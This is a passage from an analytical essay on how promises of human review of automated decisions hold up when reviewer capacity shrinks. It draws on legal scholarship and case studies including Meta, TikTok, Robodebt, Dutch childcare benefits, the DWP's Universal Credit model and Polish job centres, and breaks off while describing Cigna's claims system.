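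The law can encourage this shift in blame. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that failures in such systems are often beyond the human's control, and that British and EU law should assign responsibility in ways that avoid unnecessary "scapegoating". A claims reviewer who has only a few seconds for each file is in a similar position to the pilots. The insurer can blame the reviewer who signed the decision, even though its managers chose the software and set the pace.

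### Humans who serve other purposes

Crootof and colleagues agree with Green that humans in the loop are often ineffective. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a human to supply whatever an algorithm lacks, without considering how the two will work together. A hasty combination can have human bias and slowness as well as the machine's rigidity.

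But they also argue that correcting errors is only one of several roles a human can have. A person may be there to justify a decision, protect the dignity of those it affects, be accountable for it or slow the process down. An official who hears a claimant out and explains a refusal could be worth employing even if no more accurate than the software. Experiments that measure only accuracy would not capture this benefit.

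Inaccurate reviewers may still be useful, because they can treat defendants with dignity. This does less to defend the policies Green criticizes, since many of them present oversight as protection against errors and bias, and dignified treatment does not correct an inflated risk score.

Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to state why a human is involved and to regulate the whole system, including the software's design, the staff's training and the organization's incentives. An agency that says its reviewers are there to listen and explain would then need another way to catch errors.

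### Requiring evidence and public approval

Green wants to replace this reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to publish a written justification and get approval from the public or a democratically accountable body.

The agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable. Green would ban some uses, including police facial recognition, because greater accuracy or better oversight would not make them just. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Green considers an algorithm trustworthy if it is open to inspection and has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, with stricter standards for higher stakes.

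| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or only humans decide, with the algorithm used only where research shows it helps | Only humans decide |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or only the algorithm decides | Mostly or only humans decide, with the algorithm used only where research shows it helps |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people to make decisions with an algorithm would have to test how well they do so together. He suggests starting with quick, cheap laboratory experiments on ordinary people, then testing the staff who would use the system. The agency would go ahead only if the results suggested that the algorithm improved decisions and that staff could oversee it. It would keep monitoring afterwards, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. None of the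 policies in his survey required such tests before an agency began using an algorithm.

Green's model for public approval is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, discuss it at a public meeting and get the city council's consent. State and federal agencies could instead publish their proposals, invite comments and explain how they responded.

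This would put the burden of proof on the people with the most control over the system. In Wisconsin, officials would have had to show that judges sentence better with COMPAS before giving them the scores. In Detroit, the police would have had to test whether investigators caught wrong matches before relying on them to do so.

Deciding what counts as success can be difficult. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, sees much merit in Green's approach where there is a workable benchmark, such as avoiding deaths and injuries. But people disagree about what makes a decision fair, so no experiment can establish that a reviewer protects fundamental rights well enough. A written report could create false certainty about a political question. Green's public vote partly addresses this by letting people debate the standard, but a majority can approve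 a system that mainly harms a minority.

Laboratory results may also be a poor guide to practice. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that staff may treat an imaginary report of child abuse differently from a real one. Judges' use of risk scores has changed over time, which is why Green wants continued monitoring. His standard also favours existing human decisions, which do not have to pass the same test. Where caseworkers make many mistakes, a long approval process also harms people because those mistakes continue in the meantime.

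Green's criticism of human oversight could also apply to his own remedy. A city council that approves a long technical report without understanding it gives an algorithm a stronger claim to legitimacy than a reviewer's signature does. Green acknowledges that involving the public properly in such decisions is still an unsolved problem.

### Designing for distrust

Laux starts from the same doubts about human overseers but focuses more on how to organize their work. He borrows from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Citizens have a reason to trust the system because elections, courts and limited terms of office protect them from leaders who may be incompetent or corrupt. Laux wants similar safeguards for the overseers of AI.

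He proposes six principles: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited powers for each institution, accountability that courts can enforce, and transparency. They apply to people who help make a decision and to those who check it later, such as auditors. For example, an agency could rotate its auditors so they don't become too close to a company that might hire them again. It could also have several people judge a difficult case, so that no single person's bias or self-interest decides it.

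The heart-sound experiment shows why separate checks on an AI are useful. Most participants did not notice the AI failing, but someone comparing its recommendations with confirmed diagnoses across many patients could have seen its accuracy decline. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy doctors to detect malfunctions.

Laux recognizes that his principles can conflict. Frequent rotation may remove auditors just as they learn how a system works. Groups can amplify their members' mistakes instead of correcting them. The EU's proposed AI Act required two people to confirm certain biometric identifications, but Laux notes that a group usually needs at least three members to gain much from pooling judgments.

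Adding reviewers also helps less if they all see the same misleading output. In the last block of the heart-sound experiment, participants accepted 42 percent of the wrong recommendations. If two such reviewers made mistakes independently and either could stop a decision, about 18 percent of the wrong recommendations would get past both. But if the AI's advice misled them in the same cases, the figure would stay close to 42 percent. Laux's principles do not explain how to make the second reviewer's judgment independent. An agency could give one reviewer the original file without the AI's recommendation, though that would cost about as much as having a person decide the case from the start.

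## How the promise outlasts the capacity to review

Human review costs money on every case, and an independent second reviewer is expensive, but repeating a written promise of review costs almost nothing. An organization can therefore keep making the promise while it cuts reviewers or takes on more work. Sometimes the human check disappears in one step, as it did in Australia's Robodebt scheme for recovering welfare payments. It can also weaken gradually, without anyone deciding to break the promise.

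### Reviewer hours and cases

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on fields such as patent examination and peer review, gives the condition for proper review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of cases in a period, L is the reviewer time each case needs, and C is the reviewer time available. When V × L is larger than C, reviewers have to skip some cases or hurry.

A hypothetical benefits agency states on its website that "trained staff review our automated decisions". It handles 100,000 cases a month and has 20 reviewers, who each spend 130 hours a month on reviews. Over the next few years, it halves the number of reviewers, and the number of cases doubles.

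| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 20 | 10 |
| Reviewer hours a month | 2,600 | 1,300 |
| Cases a month | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Share of cases that could get ten minutes | 16% | 4% |
| Statement on the website | "Trained staff review our automated decisions" | "Trained staff review our automated decisions" |

To get back to 94 seconds, the agency would need 40 reviewers, four times as many as it has left. It may not realize this, because different people manage the website and the staffing. The manager who cut the reviewers' jobs was trying to meet a budget and may never have read the website. The press officer who wrote the sentence checked it against the procedure then in place, and nobody has told her that the reviewers now have a quarter of the time.

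Hiring may not solve the problem for long. Naito shows that if the workload grows by a constant percentage each year while hiring adds a constant number of reviewers, the workload eventually exceeds capacity. With 30 percent annual growth and no later hiring, doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by only 2.6 years. The result applies to fields where anyone can submit material and AI makes submitting easy. Social media fits that description better than a hospital with a stable number of patients.

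Naito calls the formula an uncalibrated hypothesis, but cites evidence that time matters. When promotions left patent examiners fewer hours for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

### Errors that nobody counts

An organization can miss the decline because it sees only the errors its reviewers catch. Suppose that 5 percent of the invented agency's automated decisions are wrong, and that reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors when they have 94 seconds but 30 percent when they have 23. At first they correct 3,000 errors a month and miss 2,000. After the cuts they still correct 3,000, but they miss 7,000. A manager tracking monthly corrections would see no change.

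*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an analysis of AI agents that work across organizations, uses the term "oversight saturation" for activity that outpaces its human overseers, and warns that their scrutiny can weaken long before any visible failure. People outside the organization have even less evidence of this weakening, since a claimant receives a decision letter but never sees how many reviewers were on duty.

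### Wording that stays true

Vague wording makes drift harder to prove. If the agency had written "humans are involved in our decisions", that would be true while officers decided every case with advice from the software, still true if they only approved the software's decisions, and arguably true if they checked a 2 percent sample. The more specific promise "An officer reads your file before we refuse your claim" would be false for nearly everyone by the time the agency moved to sampling.

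A lawyer who expects the process to change therefore has a good reason to prefer the vaguer sentence, even without meaning to mislead anyone. But the public may still believe that an officer reads every file, as one used to.

### Meta

Until 2025, people did almost all of Meta's reviews of whether new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp might harm users. On May 31, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported, based on internal documents, that the company would soon automate up to 90 percent of these reviews. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an "instant decision". People would still review some projects, but no longer by default.

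Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that it still used "human expertise" for "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. The internal documents showed that Meta was considering automation in areas such as youth risk and AI safety, which doesn't necessarily contradict the reply, because a change to an app for teenagers can be trivial. In October, Meta cut more than 100 privacy and risk staff, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. A memo attributed the cuts to the move from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more automated process. Meta therefore used at least some of the time that automation saved to reduce its staff.

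Those reviews assess products. Content moderation is closer to the automated decisions that affect particular people, because it can remove someone's post or close their account. Meta's statements and the reported changes ran as follows:

- On February 25, 2025, Meta's Chris Yiu told British MPs that the company had 40,000 people working on trust and safety, according to the transcript in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025).
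- In May 2025, Meta said that using AI to screen out harmless posts "frees up capacity for our reviewers" to concentrate on content more likely to break its rules.
- The following March, Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI and rely less on outside companies for moderation. It added that "people will remain at the center of our approach".
- By June 2026, AI had replaced about half of all human review requests, and Meta planned to raise that to nine in ten for some types of content by the end of the year. This comes from a Financial Times report summarized in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*.
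- On November 25, 2026, the Guardian reported that Meta employees had described "skeleton teams", some of which had at times lost half or two-thirds of their staff, as quoted by Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains that keeping people "central" means having experts set the policies, train the models and check their performance. Experts also make high-risk decisions, such as the final ruling on an appeal against losing an account. Most of this work does not involve anyone in the decision on a particular post, so it would not put a human in the loop as Brennan-Marquez and colleagues define the term. Meta's statement could remain true even if no person saw nine out of ten disputed posts.

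The record does not prove that Meta's promise became false. Yiu gave a number of employees but did not say that a person checked every post. The commitment on account appeals is specific enough that Meta could break it, but the employees' complaints do not establish that it has. According to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the employees told the Guardian that the AI struggles with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users find it harder to get mistakes corrected.

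Meta answered that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans and found 10 percent more violations, and that users can appeal. If those results are right, many users may be better off with less human review. But the figures are averages, and they could improve even if results got worse in some languages.

The test results also do not show whether the remaining reviewers have more time for each case. A team that lost half its requests and half its staff would have the same time per case. If it lost half its requests but two-thirds of its staff, the time per case would fall by a third, and the cases would probably be harder because the software had taken the easy ones. The press reports do not match staff cuts to workloads, so outsiders cannot tell whether a given team gained or lost time.

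### TikTok

TikTok was already relying heavily on automation when it praised its human moderators to MPs:

- In October 2024, while planning an earlier round of British job cuts, the company said that automated technologies removed 80 percent of the content that broke its rules, according to TBIJ's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024).
- On February 25, 2025, its public policy director, Ali Law, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that AI referred some material, such as possible hate or misinformation, to moderators who used their "nuance, skills and training". He said TikTok had "tens of thousands" of trust and safety professionals.
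- On April 10, 2025, in TikTok's *Follow-ups from 25 February oral evidence session* (2025), Law wrote that AI reviewed every upload, which was then "escalated for human review if potential issues are identified".
- In August 2025, TikTok announced cuts to its British moderation team. They put more than 400 London jobs at risk, according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025).
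- On November 7, 2025, Law told the committee that the evidence suggested the changes would "speed up and improve the efficacy of moderation".

The committee said that the greater use of AI "directly contradicts" TikTok's earlier emphasis on human moderators, The Independent reported. TikTok replied that it had long combined AI with human moderators and would continue to do so. Both statements can be true. The company never promised a fixed number of moderators, but it had told MPs that some judgments needed human skill, so the MPs could reasonably ask who would now make those judgments.

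The promise of human review can outlast the London cuts partly because people elsewhere will do some of the reviewing. Law's letter mentioned third parties and specialist teams, and Sky News understood that agency workers in other countries would replace some of the London moderators. The loss of review capacity is therefore smaller than the cuts suggest, though they don't show whether the new reviewers have the same training or time.

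The April 2025 letter is harder to defend. Read literally, it means that a person looks at any upload the AI flags as a possible problem. But TikTok had said six months earlier that automated technologies removed most violating content. The wording may have meant only that the AI escalates some cases. If so, it was already misleading before the London cuts, and the cuts did not make it false.

MPs also complained that TikTok had not shared the data or risk assessment behind its plans. In a letter after another hearing, TikTok (2026) gave the committee these worldwide results:

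| | Last quarter of 2024 | Last quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 153 million | 175 million |
| Misinformation videos removed | 1.3 million | 2.8 million |
| Removed within 24 hours | 87.8% | 93.7% |
| Removed before anyone viewed them | 80.1% | 93% |

The figures support TikTok's claim that moderation became faster, but they don't show that it became more accurate. If the software wrongly removes a video before anyone sees it, the figure in the last row still improves. The rise in misinformation removals could mean better detection, more misinformation or both. The letter says TikTok spent $2 billion on trust and safety in 2025, but not how many reviewers it had or how long they spent on each case.

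Jacobs reports in *TikTok boss defends AI use* that by late 2025 TikTok put the automated share of removals at up to 85 percent. Applying the 80 and 85 percent shares to the totals in the table gives a rough estimate of 31 million removals involving people in the last quarter of 2024 and 26 million a year later, a fall of about 14 percent. If TikTok cut its worldwide reviewer hours by less than that, the remaining moderators may have had more time for each removal. But these figures omit the videos that moderators examined and left up.

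The only figure for an individual moderator's workload is second-hand. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard's *TikTok*, a member said that one of the British moderators had to check 1,200 videos every working day. That is 24 seconds per video over an eight-hour day. An experienced moderator can recognize some violations faster, but 24 seconds leaves little time to research a political claim or work out whether a joke is a threat.

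### The US Social Security Administration

The Social Security Administration, which pays US retirement and disability benefits, has also cut staff while adding automation. It lost about 7,500 employees, or 13 percent, between January 2025 and January 2026, according to CBPP's *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*. If the total workload had stayed the same, each remaining employee would have had about 15 percent more work.

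The agency also introduced an AI agent on its phone lines. Former officials told KFF Health News that an earlier administration had tested the product and judged it not ready. In February 2026, the agency was moving more employees to the phones, including some who normally process retirement and disability claims. Employees feared that backlogs would grow, according to Nextgov's *Social Security is directing employees who normally process benefits to answer phones* (2026).

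The agency had told Congress in November that its processing centers' backlog, once 6 million cases, had fallen by nearly 20 percent. This suggests that having fewer staff does not always lengthen a backlog. But staff can also shorten a backlog by spending less time on each case, and the figure came too early to show the effect of the February reassignments.

These accounts document a loss of staff but no public promise that a person would review each claim. They describe the AI agent as answering calls, not deciding claims. They therefore show how quickly a public body can lose capacity, but not that a promise of human review became false.

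### Checking whether reviewers gained time

Meta's claim that automation frees reviewers for harder work is reasonable in principle. After the cuts, the invented agency could still spend ten minutes on each of 7,800 cases a month. If its software decided the other 192,200 correctly, claimants might be better off than when every case got 94 seconds of review.

Reviewers get more time for each case only if the organization lets them keep the time that automation saves. If software takes over 90 percent of cases and the organization dismisses 90 percent of its reviewers, the rest have no more time per case than before. If it dismisses only half, the rest have five times as long.

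*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, suggests measurements that would help test the claim. An organization can compare the typical review time with the time a competent reviewer needs, and how often reviewers override the software with its measured error rate. If the software is wrong in 10 percent of the cases it refers to reviewers, and they override it in only 1 percent of all referred cases, they are missing at least nine out of ten errors.

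The organization also has to check the cases that no reviewer sees, because the software may misclassify a hard case as easy. Skilled staff could decide a random sample of these cases again without seeing the software's answer. Meta's audits of its automated risk decisions could serve this purpose if the auditors assess each project from scratch.

The paper also recommends testing reviewers with planted errors. These errors have to be hard to spot, or the tests will not show whether reviewers are using their extra time on hard cases. A reviewer with 23 seconds might notice that a claimant's date of birth is missing, but would be unlikely to discover that the software had counted the same income twice.

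## Welfare systems where the promised review was missing or thin

Human review can fail even where reviewers have enough time. In four welfare systems, the review people got fell short of what they could expect. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, no official checked the income figures behind many of the debts. Dutch caseworkers checked childcare benefit claims by hand without knowing why a computer had picked them. Polish job-centre clerks could change the category a computer gave an unemployed person, but rarely did. The human review for a British fraud model appears to work, but the government's assurance about it covers less than it seems to.

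### Robodebt

From 1991, Australia's Department of Human Services checked the earnings that welfare recipients reported against their tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave only annual totals, so a mismatch did not prove that anyone had been overpaid. To establish that, someone had to find out when the recipient had earned the money.

Staff of the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, later described how this worked in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (Meers, Durvasula and colleagues). A compliance officer took part in every investigation. The officer asked the recipient for payslips and, if none came, generally used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Under the guidelines, the officer could spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights only after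 trying every other way to get the actual fortnightly amounts. The guidelines also included a warning that averaging could make a debt too large or too small.

These guidelines were internal rules, not a public promise of human review. But they set out the check recipients had been getting, which the department dropped when it launched an automated system in July 2016. The system prompted people to enter their past earnings online. If they did not, it divided their annual income by 26 and calculated a debt from the result.

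Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in a year by working for 13 fortnights. She claimed benefits for the other 13 and correctly reported no earnings. Averaging spreads her income evenly at A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system calculates that she failed to report A$13,000 while on benefits. Her payslips would show the error, but no official has to look for them.

Officers could previously investigate only about 20,000 mismatches a year. The new system sent about 20,000 letters a week, and the department expected to make 783,000 assessments in 2016–17. The old method would have needed about 39 times as many staff hours to do that many. Meers and colleagues explain that the system could run at this scale because officers no longer had to obtain payroll records. The department weakened its review deliberately, since removing the officers' work was how the scheme saved time.

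The department argued that it used the best evidence it already had and that people could correct it. Recipients also had a legal duty to report changes in their income. In April 2017 the Ombudsman criticized the system's fairness and transparency, but accepted that the debts were accurate based on the information available when the system raised them.

Under this defence, a person's silence counts as confirming the averaged figure. But people were asked about earnings from up to six years earlier, and nobody had warned them to keep their payslips that long. Some had stopped claiming benefits and moved, so the letter never reached them.

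Public criticism had exposed the problem by the end of 2016, yet the scheme survived the Ombudsman's investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) helps explain why. It found that an official, Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman during that investigation. An earlier public inquiry, the Royal Commission, had found that at a meeting in January 2017 she did not tell the Ombudsman's staff about 2014 legal advice that averaging might be inconsistent with social security law. The Ombudsman did receive the advice, but with a false explanation that it concerned a different proposal from the scheme that went ahead. The Royal Commission also found that Wilson had taken part in a deliberate decision to withhold the original instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that the explanation was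 false.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission also found that another official, Mark Withnell, had misled colleagues in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for ministers. It made no finding of corrupt conduct against the other four people it investigated, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had authorized work on the proposal. It did not refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors because it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence.

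In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that aspects of income averaging did not comply with the law. That November, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. It later cancelled the debts that relied on averaging and repaid what it had collected. Information Age reported that 526,000 people had received debt notices by then.

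The process that Robodebt replaced protected people because the officer could get the employer's records. Human approval alone would not have been enough, because the debts would have been just as wrong if an official had approved each averaged figure without seeing any payslips. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer, Raymond Sun, who took the inquiry's key message to be that "there should have been a human in the loop", but an official like this would have met that requirement.

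The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called for safeguards beyond a human in the loop. It recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear way to seek review, plain-language explanations, and rules and algorithms open to independent experts. It also suggested a body to monitor and audit such systems. In its reply, the Australian Government spoke of putting humans "back at the centre of human services".

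Nearly three years later, an opinion article in The New Daily (2026) argued that the government had still not made the reforms to automation. It described newer Australian systems in which even a tribunal can only order a fresh assessment, which the computer then carries out. If that description is right, people can now appeal to a human, but that human cannot replace the computer's decision with their own.

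### Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefits, began using a "risk classification model" in 2013. The authority trained the model on earlier correct and incorrect applications. The model gave each new application a score between 0 and 1 based on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery. The authority approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a caseworker.

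The authority could truthfully say that a person checked the suspicious cases. Its head of benefits told the data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that the caseworker judged whether the parent was entitled to the money. The caseworker could examine the application, phone the parent, ask for documents, and release or withhold the payment. But the authority also told the regulator in writing that the caseworker "does not know why the system selects a case".

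Knowing why the model flagged a claim shows a caseworker where to look, although the claim can be checked without the reason, using the nursery contract and the parent's payments as evidence. Suppose the model flags a family mainly because the nursery is 40 kilometres from their home. A caseworker who knows this can phone the mother, learn that she works next door to the nursery, and release the payment the same day. If the caseworker knows only that the score is high, they have to search the whole file or ask the mother for every document she has.

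The missing reason also made the decision hard to contest. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), parents who asked what was wrong with their applications often got no answer because the tax authority consistently refused to explain its decisions. Even a willing caseworker could not have told parents why the model had selected them.

One of the hidden indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The regulator found that the model used it from at least March 2016 until October 2018. Non-citizens got a higher risk score, and caseworkers could not notice or object to this because they could not see the indicators.

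The tax authority argued that the model caught mistakes before parents had to make large repayments. It said that lacking Dutch citizenship was never enough alone to produce a high score, and that it removed the indicator once it no longer helped predict errors. The government also told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not mean using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty rejected this, and its objection seems right, because a model that scores foreigners differently from Dutch citizens is using nationality. Combining the indicator with others would reduce its effect but not eliminate it.

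The model was only one part of the scandal, and probably not the largest. Staff told the regulator that caseworkers received the 100 highest-scoring applications each month. At that rate, they would have received about 7,200 in six years. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. The authority also described the selection differently, saying that staff checked all applications scoring above 0.8, so the true number may have been higher. Still, with so few applications each month, the caseworkers checking them seem to have lacked information more than time.

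People caused much of the other harm without the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Parents whom the authority had labelled as fraudsters also got a second label, for deliberate intent or gross negligence, if they had to repay more than €3,000. Officials applied this second label using only this threshold, without checking whether it was true, and parents who received it lost the right to repay in instalments.

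The scandal became public in 2018. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry called the injustice unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned the following month. The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it had wrongly accused of fraud, and 19,000 had received compensation by mid-2021. The regulator learned what caseworkers could and could not see from documents and written answers it had demanded. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the state secretary responsible for the tax authority, endorsed the regulator's conclusions. Computable reported that the regulator fined the authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data. In May 2026, NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

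### Universal Credit advances

In Britain, people who cannot wait for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to pick out requests that may be fraudulent. In its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the department writes that the "ultimate safeguard" is that there is "always a human intervention and decision".

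Taken literally, this promise is too broad, because the department also mentions requests that it approves automatically. It can promise only that a person decides every request the model flags. Like the promise for WISeR, this one covers refusals better than approvals, but claimants who get the money are unlikely to mind that no person reviewed their request.

The promise seems to be true for flagged requests. UKAuthority reported that the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, described a manual review by a caseworker and no automated decisions. Better evidence comes from a critic, the campaign group Foxglove. In *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, its report on what it learned about a DWP algorithm over three years, Foxglove concedes that a caseworker reviews every case and that it could not prove the algorithm makes any decisions.

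British caseworkers know even less than the Dutch ones did. They do not see a risk score and are not told when the model has sent them a request. The department presents this as a protection against bias. Its caseworkers receive a mixture of high-risk requests and others from a comparison group, so they cannot assume that a request is suspicious just because they received it. Dutch caseworkers could infer that a case was suspicious because the system had selected it, but they could not find out why it was selected. Hiding the score can therefore make a review more independent if the reviewer has enough evidence to judge the case without it.

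A caseworker who judges one request at a time cannot see whether the model flags some groups too often. The department checked for this by comparing requests made between April 2024 and March 2025. The table shows how often the model flagged each group, and how often staff then refused the flagged requests, relative to a comparison group. A value of 2 means twice as often.

| Group | Compared with | Flagged by the model | Refused by staff once flagged |
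|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Not UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |

The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but staff found less reason to refuse the older group. It flagged people aged 66 and over 49 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, though they made only 0.1 percent of the requests. The department admits that the model is not working as well as it would expect for some age groups.

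The department doesn't give the share of flagged requests that staff approved, overriding the flag, but these ratios also set a minimum for some age groups. Staff refused flagged requests 1.22 times as often for people aged 25 to 34 as for those aged 35 to 44. Since no refusal rate can be above 100 percent, the rate for the 35-to-44 group was at most 82 percent. The rate for people aged 55 to 65 was 0.58 times the 35-to-44 rate, or at most 48 percent, so staff must have approved more than half of the flagged requests from people aged 55 to 65.

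That makes rubber-stamping unlikely. Staff clearly did not treat a flag as proof of fraud, though this does not show that they approved the right requests.

The caseworkers could not make the selection fair. They refused flagged requests from foreign and British nationals at about the same rate, but the model had flagged foreign nationals more than twice as often. Foreign nationals were therefore also more than twice as likely to go through an extra check and then get the money. The delay was usually short, with a median of one day for flagged requests that staff approved, but someone who needs an advance to buy food may still notice it.

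The department's measure of accuracy is also weak because it counts a flagged request as correctly flagged if a caseworker refuses it. If a caseworker wrongly refuses an honest claimant, the mistake raises the model's measured accuracy. The caseworker's decision is meant both to protect claimants from the model's errors and to measure how many errors it makes, but it can't fully measure them unless someone checks the refusals independently.

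The public learned about the disparities in stages. Members of Parliament had asked for the fairness results, "in confidence if necessary", according to The Stack. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, then obtained an internal analysis through a freedom of information request. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that the analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, although the department saw no immediate concerns of unfair treatment. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* adds that the department went to court to try to keep details of the model's data risks secret. In July 2025 the department published the newer figures itself.

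The department defends the model as a reasonable way to find fraud. Asking every claimant for full evidence before paying would slow everyone down, and checks guided by the model find about three times as many fraudulent requests as the same number of checks on a comparison sample. The department says the model helped to more than halve estimated fraud in advances. How much fraud remains is uncertain, since the official estimate for fraud and error together ranges from nothing to £60 million, out of £800 million paid.

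The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination", kept the model running and said it would retrain it. Its data were too limited to support that conclusion. It could measure only one of the nine characteristics protected by British equality law, age, because too few of the people flagged had answered its questions about the others. Human review of the flagged requests does not fill that gap, because a caseworker could treat every request fairly even if the model flagged far too many from one ethnic group.

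### Polish job centres

Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three categories from 2014 to 2019. A clerk interviewed each person at a computer, and the system scored each piece of information from 0 to 8, according to GISWatch. The total score determined the person's category, which determined what help they could apply for. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that 2 percent of the unemployed were in the first category, 65 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third.

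Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, that the Polish system shut many unemployed people out of job programmes and left them with no right of appeal. The clerk was therefore the main human safeguard. Unlike Australian debtors, unemployed Poles met this person face to face and could explain that they had a sick parent or a broken-down car. The clerk could then change their category, but seldom did.

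The argument for the system was consistency, though rules applied consistently can still be bad. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* describes the system as a "supposedly neutral" technical tool for sorting people, and a computer that asks everyone the same questions should treat similar answers alike. On that view, clerks were right to leave most results alone, because frequent changes would have brought back the differences between clerks. However, the question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 fixed answers, and a person whose obstacle was not among them would get a category based on the nearest one.

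### Why a low override rate is not proof

The Polish clerks' review may have been nominal, but their rare changes don't prove it, because an accurate system with careful reviewers would also produce a low override rate. If clerks change one category in 100, the other 99 may have been correct or may have gone unchecked.

| Share of the computer's categories that are wrong | Most errors the clerks could have caught |
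|---|---|
| 1% | All of them |
| 5% | One in five |
| 20% | One in 20 |

The first and last rows have the same override rate, but the first would be an excellent result and the last a damning one. Even the first row shows only what is possible, because clerks might have changed the wrong 1 in 100 decisions and caught no errors.

Someone can check a debt like those in Robodebt by adding up the payslips, but no similar record exists for a person's "employment potential", so it is harder to say what share of the Polish categories were wrong. If someone in the third category finds a job within a month, the category may have been wrong, or they may have been lucky. If they stay unemployed for two years, the category may have been right, or it may have kept them out of training they needed. Any measure of the error rate therefore depends partly on what the government thinks each category is for.

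The override rate also doesn't capture some of the influence clerks may have had. They conducted the interviews, and an answer such as "I look after my mother and the bus doesn't run" might have fitted several of the 22 options. A sympathetic clerk who knew the system could have chosen the one that led to more help. The clerk would have used human judgment, good or bad, but the records would show only that the clerk agreed with the computer.

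Clerks may also have accepted results they disagreed with because changing a category could take extra time or require an explanation to a manager. To tell agreement from deference, a second clerk could interview some of the same people without seeing the computer's result. If the second clerks chose a different category for 20 people in 100 while the first clerks had changed only one, the first clerks were probably deferring to the computer. If the two figures were close, the low override rate would mostly reflect agreement, though the clerks and the computer could still share a mistaken idea of who deserves help.

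Poland stopped using the system in 2019, after what GISWatch calls a "successful human rights intervention".

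## Health insurers and the doctor who was said to decide

Unemployed Poles could talk to the clerk who had the power to change their category, but American patients usually do not meet the doctor who reviews their insurance claim. They may know of that doctor only from a signature on a refusal. Patients have sued two large insurers, Cigna and UnitedHealth, alleging that software made decisions the companies' documents had reserved for doctors or clinical staff. Neither case has gone to trial.

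### How Cigna's PxDx works

In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a blood test that confirmed he lacked vitamin D. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill because it considered the test not "medically necessary". The denial letter was signed by a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. A joint investigation by the news outlets ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found that she had refused about 60,000 claims in a single month.

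The refusal came from a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Using internal documents and interviews with former employees, ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna handled these claims as follows:

1. After treating the patient, a doctor sends Cigna a claim with codes for the procedure and the diagnosis.
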